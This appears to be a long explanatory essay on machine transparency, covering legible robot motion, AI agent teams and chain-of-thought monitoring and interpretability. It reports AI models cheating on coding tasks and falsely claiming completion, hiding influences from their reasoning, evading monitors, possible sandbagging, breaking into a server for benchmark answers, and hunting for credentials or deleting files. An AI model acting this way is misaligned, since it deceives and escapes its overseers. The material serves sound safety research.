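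All three properties depend on the observer's model of the machine, which may be wrong. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot takes a roundabout route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The route seems odd to an observer who doesn't know about the arm. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that a planner must therefore evaluate its plans from the perspective of someone who may have an inaccurate model of the machine.

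The robot could take the route people expect, or it could explain the arm. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) covers both approaches and treats explanation as a way to correct people's false beliefs about the robot. For calibrated trust, correcting the belief is usually better. If an operator wrongly thinks rain doesn't slow the aircraft, a plan that matches this expectation will look fine, but the aircraft will arrive late. It would do better to fly around the rain and send a short message explaining why.

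### Tests with people

Dragan and Srinivasa tested legible and predictable motion online with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Other participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the real one matched it on a seven-point scale. The predictable paths were rated 0.8 points higher than the legible ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but small.

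HERB's predictable path matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought the robot's hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. A single model of efficient movement cannot match the expectations of observers who disagree this much about what a machine can do.

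The benefit of exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, 297 people watched a dot whose path departed from the efficient route by one of seven amounts. As the departure grew, legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate bend, and more of them suspected that the dot was heading for neither goal.

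The two-cove calculation leaves out this effect because it allows only two destinations. Suppose the searcher starts with a 10% suspicion that the aircraft is doing something else, such as malfunctioning, and in that case would give any particular path a probability of 0.05. With the moderate bend, the searcher is still 73% sure of the north cove. If the bend is so extreme that the path's probability falls to 0.003 for the north cove and 0.001 for the south, the path still favours the north by three to one, but the searcher is now 74% sure that the aircraft is doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path.

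In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested whether legible motion helps people work, a question that videos leave out. They had 18 people fill tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

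When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. They did not finish the order significantly faster, partly because some hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. Functional motion was clearly the worst, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible path from a small set to represent it. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them, when in fact a partly random algorithm had produced its path.

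Participants trusted the robot less when its motion was functional than when it was legible or predictable, but their trust did not differ significantly between the last two. There was little reason for it to differ, because legible motion shows where a machine is going but not whether it should go there, and the robot made no wrong choices for participants to catch. On the rain mission, for example, the aircraft could make its destination obvious from the first minute and still arrive 20 minutes late.

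### When the observer is another machine

The ground vehicle could use Bayes' rule to infer the aircraft's goal from its flight path, and might have to if the radio failed. Normally the aircraft can transmit its goal. The ground vehicle then doesn't have to infer it, but has to rely on the aircraft's report. The table shows how much of each kind of message the ground vehicle could check.

| Message | Example from the aircraft | What the ground vehicle can check | What it must take on trust |
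|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state | "2 km west of the north cove, 40% fuel" | The position, once its own sensors detect the aircraft | The fuel level |
| Declared plan | "Searching the north cove from 14:10 to 14:40" | Whether the aircraft arrives and follows the route | Whether it will keep to the rest of the plan |
| Capability description | "Can detect a swimmer from 100 metres up" | Past results, or a trial with a dummy | Performance in untested conditions, such as heavy rain |
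| Report of results | "North cove searched, nobody found" | The flight track and images, if the aircraft sends them | That the images cover everything the camera should have seen |

The report of results matters most and is the hardest to check, because the only complete check is to search the cove again. A digital signature can prove that the message came from the aircraft and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the cove is empty.

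Actions can mislead too. Chakraborti and colleagues describe planning to hide an agent's goal as the reverse of planning to make it clear, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. An aircraft could mislead the searcher by bending its path towards the wrong cove. But a false approach takes time and fuel, while a false message takes almost none of either, so movement is often somewhat better evidence of a goal.

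AI agents that work through software now exchange the same kinds of information. Under Agent2Agent, a standard Google released in 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills and how to contact it. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's status and receive the result. Companies can connect their agents without having to reveal the agents' internal reasoning, memory or tools, but the agent that sent the task is left with a capability description and a result, the two rows of the table that are hardest to verify. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools and data. A model that uses it likewise chooses tools from descriptions that the tools' providers wrote.

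Some results are much easier to check in software than on a beach. An agent that receives a program can run it on test data, and one that receives a quotation can look it up. The sender's reasoning matters less when the receiver can easily test the result and does so.

### Two-way transparency

A machine will also coordinate badly if its model of its human teammates is wrong. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) therefore distinguishes two directions of transparency. Robot-to-human transparency covers the machine's purpose, task, analysis and surroundings. Robot-of-human transparency covers what the machine has inferred about its human teammates. It includes a teamwork model, which records who is responsible for each task and the machine's current level of autonomy, and a human state model, which estimates whether a person is overloaded, frustrated or tired.

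Showing these estimates lets people correct them. For example, the infantry robot with the icon display showed its estimate of what its squad was doing. If it showed the squad moving forward when the soldiers had taken cover, they could see the mistake before it affected the robot's next decision. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) uses this robot to extend the earlier three-level display model in both directions, so that people can adjust each part of the agent's reasoning as well as see it. In one example, an operator tells a planning agent to ignore one of the three constraints it has considered, because the operator has intelligence reports that the agent lacks.

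Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues had not yet tested the controls for making such corrections when they published the extended model. Their experiments showed that people benefited from seeing more of the agent, but did not show that the agent benefited from learning more about people. People also need to notice when something requires correction. In a flight-planning study that Chen and colleagues cite, 36% of the participants who saw a system's poor suggestion before exploring the options themselves chose it.

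The teamwork model is probably the easier part to get right, because people usually know which jobs they have accepted. On the rain mission, the operator may assume that the aid accounts for all the weather, while the aid's designers assumed that the operator would check for rain. Nobody then has the job of comparing the pieces of weather information, even though each piece is available to somebody. A line on the screen reading "Weather check: operator" would reveal the misunderstanding, even without any information about the rain.

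Estimates of a person's state are more difficult. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, so that the machine can detect when the person is struggling. The panel that showed Army aviators their estimated workload was a simple display of such an estimate, and it had mixed results. Lyons suggests that a robot could offer to take on more when a person is overloaded, or even take control if fatigue makes the person unsafe. It makes sense to let people overrule the machine about who is doing which job, but less sense to let a driver cancel every fatigue warning, because an exhausted driver may be a poor judge of their own exhaustion.

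### Teams of AI agents

Teams of language-model agents can be used to test whether it is enough for agents to see one another's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers. The agents could not see one another's reasoning or conversations, but they shared a folder of files, and in some versions they could also exchange messages.

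In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and their business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both goals because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated nobody without sepsis. The researchers compared how teams and single agents handled this trade-off. They used the single agent's choice as the target because they thought it showed what a well-informed decision-maker with sound values would do.

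The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's. The share fell by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, by about 35 points with two others, and by 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave on another task.

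Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models but was unreliable overall. Two changes worked better. In one, the manager appointed a programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document listing the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. Only the combination brought teams close to single-agent behaviour fairly consistently, and even that closed only part of the gap for one model on the news task.

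The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had discovered that it was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm but ignored it, justified it or treated it as somebody else's problem. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged across models. It also shows how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for the three recorded behaviours.

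| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead seems to have helped mainly because somebody now tested and fixed the program. The document barely changed those behaviours, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. This analysis is only suggestive, because the model that read the transcripts already had the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

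Any of the programmers could have tested the finished program, because the files were in a shared folder and every agent could run commands. A lack of information therefore does not fully explain their failure. Making more information visible does little if no agent has the job of looking at it, and an agent that finds a problem may lack the authority to fix it. Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not solve the problem, nor did telling them to report concerns to the manager. Giving one agent both the job of checking and the power to change other agents' work was more effective.

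Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often the right behaviour, because an agent that rewrote its colleagues' files whenever it saw fit could also do harm. Naming a lead limits that power to one agent, but the team then depends heavily on that agent's judgement. In a further test, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead raised the ethical quality of one model's team proposals above that of a single agent. For most of the other models, the gap between team and single agent was smaller to begin with.

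All five models came from one company, so teams of other models, or of agents from several companies, may behave differently. No version of the team let agents read one another's reasoning, so the experiments also don't show whether agents would catch more problems if they could.

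## The written reasoning of language-model agents

Most current language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, although the agents in those teams could not read one another's. This text, called a chain of thought, seems to combine the advantages of a live display and an explanation, because it appears before the action and gives reasons in ordinary language. For example, before recommending a vehicle, a language model doing the vehicle aid's job might write that the aircraft needs 18 minutes, that rain will add 20, and that the boat will therefore arrive first. If it wrote nothing about rain, an operator or a monitoring program could notice the omission and stop the mission. But this check works only if the text contains the reasons that led to the recommendation, and it may contain only some of them.

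### Text as working memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. Its developers give it problems and use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce the kinds of writing that lead to correct answers. The reward usually depends on the answer alone, so the training doesn't directly require the chain of thought to be complete or candid.

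Models still have to write out much of their reasoning on hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere, bases this argument on the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. Within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow cannot finish in one pass, so the model has to write down its intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper for long multiplication.

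The argument applies only to long chains of steps. A current model can add 20 to 18 and compare the result with 30 without writing anything. The vehicle planner could therefore take the rain into account or ignore it without the text showing which, and it could also write down a reason other than the one behind its decision.

### What the text leaves out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) was an early test of whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When they switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the test was a hard one because a model can copy a hinted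 answer without writing out any reasoning.

Google DeepMind researchers based a more hopeful argument on that distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They reasoned that if a model needs the text to do something harmful, a monitor that reads the text has a good chance of catching it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) weakens this argument by demonstrating monitoring failures on problems that the model could not solve without writing. A model may need the text for only part of a problem. For example, the vehicle planner might have to write out a complicated route but still leave out why it preferred the aircraft.

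OpenAI no longer treats faithfulness as the goal. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it too strict a requirement and possibly impossible to measure. They prefer monitorability, which is whether a monitor can predict a particular property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. In their example, a model doing long multiplication leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not fully faithful to the calculation, but a monitor that knows what 2 × 2 is can still follow it. A chain of thought can also be faithful but useless to a monitor, for example if it is in French and the monitor reads only English.

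### Who sees the reasoning

Developers see the most of a model's written reasoning. OpenAI runs automated monitors over the reasoning of models in training and of agents that work inside the company. The monitors look for misbehaviour such as reward hacking (earning credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). They are usually language models themselves, because there is too much reasoning for people to read. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports this conclusion from an investigation of an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test.

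| Reader | What that reader gets |
|---|---|
| The developer and its monitors | The full text, usually with the agent's actions |
| Users of OpenAI's reasoning models | A summary |
| Users of Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 | A summary, as of December 2025 |
| Users of some open-weight models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.3-Flash | The full text |
| Outside investigators | The full text, if the developer provides it |

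Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. One reason for withholding the full text is that competitors can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, also presents protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety.

These motives are reasonable, but a user who reads a summary has to trust that it reflects the chain of thought and that the chain of thought reflects the decision, and can check neither. Outside investigators have been in a better position. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said that the investigation relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

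### Three kinds of test

To measure monitorability, researchers must check the monitor's verdict against what the model actually did. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three methods to determine this.

In an *intervention* test, researchers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For the vehicle planner, they might add a line saying that the commander prefers the aircraft. If the planner then recommends the aircraft more often, the line must have caused the increase, and the monitor should find evidence of its influence in the reasoning. In one actual test, the added information was a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In another, it was that the user had written the story the model was judging. The researchers always tell the monitor that the added information was present, even when it was not, so the monitor cannot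 get the answer from the prompt.

A *process* test uses problems that have only a few known solutions. For one physics question about the speed of a muon, experts listed three routes to the answer, each using particular principles of relativity. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly taken one of these routes, so the monitor should find it in the model's written reasoning. The test cannot measure false alarms, because a model that answers incorrectly may still have used the right principle and made an arithmetic error. It also assumes that the experts did not miss a route, which will become less safe to assume as models improve at mathematics and physics.

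In an *outcome-property* test, the result alone reveals the behaviour. For example, some of the programming tasks are impossible, so a model whose code passes all the tests must have cheated. The monitor has to detect the cheating from the model's reasoning. This was easy in one sample, because the model described its trick as "arguably cheating". In another, the model cheated without mentioning it and told the user that it had fixed the problem.

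### The g-mean² score

A monitor has much the same job as the operator of the vehicle aid, since it has to catch what is wrong and leave the rest alone. Guan and colleagues score it by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property. The true negative rate (TNR) is how often it does not flag a case that lacks the property. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.

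Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 100 runs. The monitor flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. Its TPR is 0.8 and its TNR is 0.9, so it scores 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 80% of runs but would score 0. Flagging every run would also score 0, and flagging runs by coin toss would score 0.25. If the agent cheated in 60 of the 100 runs and the two rates stayed the same, the score would still be 0.72, so it allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates.

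Intervention tests need an adjustment. Suppose that the planner recommends the aircraft in 40% of runs without the line about the commander and in 80% with it. Some of the recommendations in the second group would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. But the line must account for at least half of them:

(80% − 40%) / 80% = 0.5

The monitor therefore gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags half of those recommendations. If it flags 40% of them, its adjusted TPR is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The TNR is the geometric mean of the rates with and without the line. If these are 0.90 and 0.95, the TNR is about 0.92, and the monitor's score is 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74.

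A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms when cheating is rare. If one run in 1,000 involves cheating, the first monitor, which scored 0.72, will catch 80 of the 100 cheats in 100,000 runs and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. Guan and colleagues did not tune their monitors to a fixed false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. They expect the rate to be lower there than in the tests, and say that false alarms have not been a major obstacle in monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents.

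### What the tests found

Most of the models that Guan and colleagues tested were fairly easy to monitor. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the actions and final answer, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had mentioned so few of the hints, had the least monitorable reasoning. That ranking may be slightly unfair, because all the monitors were OpenAI models and may have been better at following the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

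Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which has similar ability and is easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues call the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

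The clearest failures came from tasks made impossible by a broken tool or a missing image. Some models falsely reported that they had finished, and their reasoning gave no sign that the report was false. This is what one would expect from the working-memory argument, since a model doesn't need to plan to say that a job is done.

Guan and colleagues also checked whether their tests would detect damage to the reasoning caused by training. They rewarded one model for writing text from which its later actions were hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter and eventually consisted of filler words such as "Weasel", and its score fell sharply. When they penalised another model only for mentioning three topics, just one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline, and it was small, so a developer that ran only a few tests could easily have missed it.

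Ordinary reinforcement learning did not seem to do the same damage. In two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip midway through one of them. A further decline, on a test of deliberate underperformance, turned out to be a measurement error. By that stage the intervention hardly affected the model, so there was mostly no influence for the monitor to detect. The newer method uses some of the runs to check whether the intervention had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score.

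Other developers have begun to use these tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash and finds them equally monitorable on the process tests and on one of the intervention tests.

### Readability, coverage and other measures

Google DeepMind uses a simpler method, which Emmons and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A language model grades existing chains of thought on legibility, which is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers checked that the grades fell when they deliberately damaged the text, and the leading models they tested scored highly.

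This method needs no special prompts or known solutions, so developers can apply it to almost any task. But it cannot show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. Suppose the planner picks the aircraft because the commander prefers it, then writes a clear argument based on arrival times and fuel. The argument could get full marks for readability and coverage, while an intervention test would show that it omitted the commander's preference. Emmons and colleagues present their grades as a measure of how models reason by default, and say that developers still need separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

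Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Guan and colleagues treat monitorability as dependent on both the model and the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same g-mean² score but treats monitorability as a property of the model alone, so a score that rose because of a better monitor would look like an improvement in the model. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score, from the MonitorBench benchmark, which counts how often the monitor detects an influence but does not penalize false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they all report "monitorability".

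Tests of this kind are also weak evidence about a model that behaves differently when observed. OpenAI warned about this in a study of *controllability*, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning on request. If a model can reshape its reasoning when a monitor is watching, ordinary tests may make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's models had very little controllability when it published the study in March 2026, but a model it released six months later had much more.

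### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in the system card, the safety document published with it, that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card at length. When Astra wrote chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 1.7% and 16.1% of the time. Astra could also do more without written reasoning. When it attempted something harmful in a test and knew about a monitor, it sometimes cut its reasoning disproportionately short. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch the model secretly trying to underperform on a test.

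Other results were more reassuring. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said that the monitors in actual use, which see actions as well as reasoning, still worked reliably. When researchers asked Astra to solve an extra mathematics problem in secret, a monitor with full access and instructions to look for such problems always detected it. The card infers that evasion may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. The LessWrong essay calls this too optimistic, because a model can write down harmless-looking facts that help with a harmful plan without stating the plan. This objection seems right, and the mathematics test does not rule it out.

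The public argument was mostly about the model's design. Shortly before the release, the technology news site *The Information* reported that Astra used *recurrent depth*. A network with this design runs the same text through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. This lets it take more steps in a single pass, which weakens the main reason to expect long reasoning to appear in the text. With enough repetition, a model might need to write out very little of its reasoning.

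Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst single development so far for AI safety, and worried mainly that developers would keep increasing the hidden reasoning until chains of thought were useless for oversight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and warned that confused reporting could set off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning. Some critics then softened their criticism of Astra itself, but not of where the technique might lead.

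Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that the design is to blame. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and recheck their work less often, so they need less written reasoning. Raschka notes that one GPT-5.6 model, Luna, used 80% more tokens than another, Sol, to reach similar performance, yet nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This is a good explanation of shorter reasoning in general, but not of why Astra shortened its reasoning more when it was doing something harmful under observation.

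The LessWrong essay accepts that recurrent depth played only a limited part but argues that growing ability cannot explain the whole decline. Monitorability fell further than earlier trends suggested, and it fell most on tests where a model might have something to hide. Among other possible causes, Astra's training data may have included many descriptions of how companies monitor reasoning, or training may have accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning. Outsiders cannot determine the cause because OpenAI has not published details of the design or training. The essay adds that OpenAI's explanation would be more worrying if true, because a company can avoid a particular design more easily than it can stop making its models more capable.

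### Why visibility is falling

OpenAI returned to these causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by Wang, Low and colleagues published on 10 November 2026. They tracked two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: reasoning without a chain of thought and controlling what the chain of thought contains. They did not measure monitorability directly.

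| Stage of development | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Better prediction | More reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some new designs | More reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | More training of this kind | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training data | Text written by other models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

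Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Their study gives some support to both sides of the Astra dispute. Better pretraining alone can reduce what a model needs to write, as OpenAI had said, but design can contribute too, as its critics feared. The study does not show how much each contributed in Astra.

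The result for reinforcement learning appears to contradict the earlier finding that such training did little harm, but the two studies measured different things. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the task and the test. A model that can control its reasoning on request will not necessarily hide anything. The effect of such training may also have changed, because Korbak said that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

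The evidence on pretraining is harder to dismiss. In the LessWrong essay *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects results showing that models do more without written reasoning as their perplexity improves. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and developers always try to improve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. Based on the model's general ability, draganover would have expected 5 to 9 minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

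Developers can also make the reasoning less revealing by mistake. If they reward a model for chains of thought that look good, it may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. OpenAI tries to avoid strong pressure of this kind but found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training. It concluded that the effects were probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

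On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected. AISI tracks these properties when it tests new models before release. Its finding matters because AISI, which does not build the models, agrees with a company that does.

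The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on artificial documents. All three improved. The method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. But it puts direct pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI tries to avoid. Success on deliberately damaged test models also does not show that the method would work on a model like Astra.

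### Between a live display and an explanation

Like a live display, a chain of thought is available before the agent acts, so a monitor can use it to stop the agent. But a display's designer chooses what each symbol represents and can check that it is accurate, whereas nobody chooses what a chain of thought will represent, since training favours whatever writing helps the model reach a good answer. The text often reads like an explanation, although the model writes it while working towards the answer, not afterwards for someone who has asked why. In this respect it is most like a student's rough working in an exam, which often shows where a mistake happened but was never meant to be a full account.

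An agent's written reasoning is more useful to some readers than to others. A developer's monitor can compare the full text with what the agent does next, and an investigator can use the same text as a record. A user usually gets only a summary, which has the same weaknesses as other explanations written by language models. It may make the user more confident in the answer without making the answer easier to check.

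How much trust a clean chain of thought justifies depends on whether the agent would need to reason in writing to misbehave. Suppose 1% of runs involve sabotage and a monitor wrongly flags 10% of innocent runs. If the sabotage takes long planning and the monitor catches 80% of it, a run that passes the monitor has about a 0.2% chance of being sabotaged. If the sabotage is simple and the monitor catches only 20%, the chance is still about 0.9%, so passing is almost no evidence that the run is innocent. As models learn to do more without writing, more kinds of sabotage will become this hard to catch.

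Developers have to measure monitorability again for each new model, because the trust that was reasonable for Sol's reasoning is too high for Astra's. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), developers include these results in what they report to the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice. Where an agent could do serious harm in one simple step, developers should rely mainly on checks of the action itself or on methods that look for reasoning inside the network. Suspicious text is still worth investigating in any model, but its absence doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

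## Reading the internal state of a neural network

A developer who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can still examine its calculation. Suppose the vehicle planner recommends the aircraft and writes nothing about rain. Its developer can read every weight (a number fixed by training) and every activation (a temporary number that a layer produces as the model reads a particular mission), but none of these numbers has a label. Llama 3.3, a fairly ordinary open model, has 70 billion weights, and no single one stands for rain. The developer has to work out which patterns of numbers correspond to rain, and then whether those patterns affected the choice.

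Researchers read a network's internal state mainly with probes, sparse features, tracing, and models that describe activations in words. Each result is partly an interpretation, so it needs to be checked for faithfulness like any other explanation, even when it looks like a direct view into the network.

### Probes

A probe is a small formula that estimates from a model's activations whether a concept is present. To build one for rain, researchers run the planner on many missions with and without rain, record the activations at one layer, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The usual form is linear inside the brackets:

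P(rain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The term w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The number b sets the threshold, and the rest of the formula converts the total into a probability.

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose w is (2, −1, 1) and b is −1.5. If the activations are (0.9, −0.2, 0.5), then w · h is 2.5 and the probe gives a 73% chance of rain. If they are (0.1, 0.4, 0.3), then w · h is 0.1 and the chance is 20%.

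The arithmetic is exact, but what it measures is less certain. If all the rainy missions in the training examples were also long, the probe may have learned to detect length. Even if the probe does detect rain, that doesn't show that the planner used this information. To test that, researchers *steer* the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations, then watch what it does. If the planner sends the boat on a dry mission, the direction probably affects the choice. Steering in random directions provides a control, because any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour.

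The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. To build the probe, the researchers compared average activations on prompts that called a situation a test with those on prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with another method.

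Steering was more informative. When the researchers suppressed directions found in a similar way, an early version of the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Random directions had smaller or insignificant effects. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. Even so, the steered model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models without steering.

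### Sparse features

A probe finds only what researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a dictionary of patterns without a list of concepts to start from. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few dictionary entries:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes nearly all the f values to zero. The planner's activations on one mission might be 2.1 times feature 4,071 plus 0.8 times feature 112, plus a remainder that the dictionary can't account for. Those numbers are measured, but a person or another model writes the label "rain" for feature 4,071 after looking at the texts on which it is most active.

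Steering, which means suppressing or amplifying a feature, can reveal effects that the feature's label doesn't suggest. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign some code and searched the computer's memory for them while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the feature, the model searched less and pursued the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. The researchers believe the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Strong activity could therefore come before either a violation or a refusal, so the feature is a poor measure of bad intent.

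Steering the model towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A monitor that checked only for signs of anger would therefore have missed the emotions that increased destructive actions.

### Tracing

Tracing works back from one output to the features that produced it. The result is an *attribution graph*, which gives an estimate of each feature's influence based on how the output would change if that feature changed slightly.

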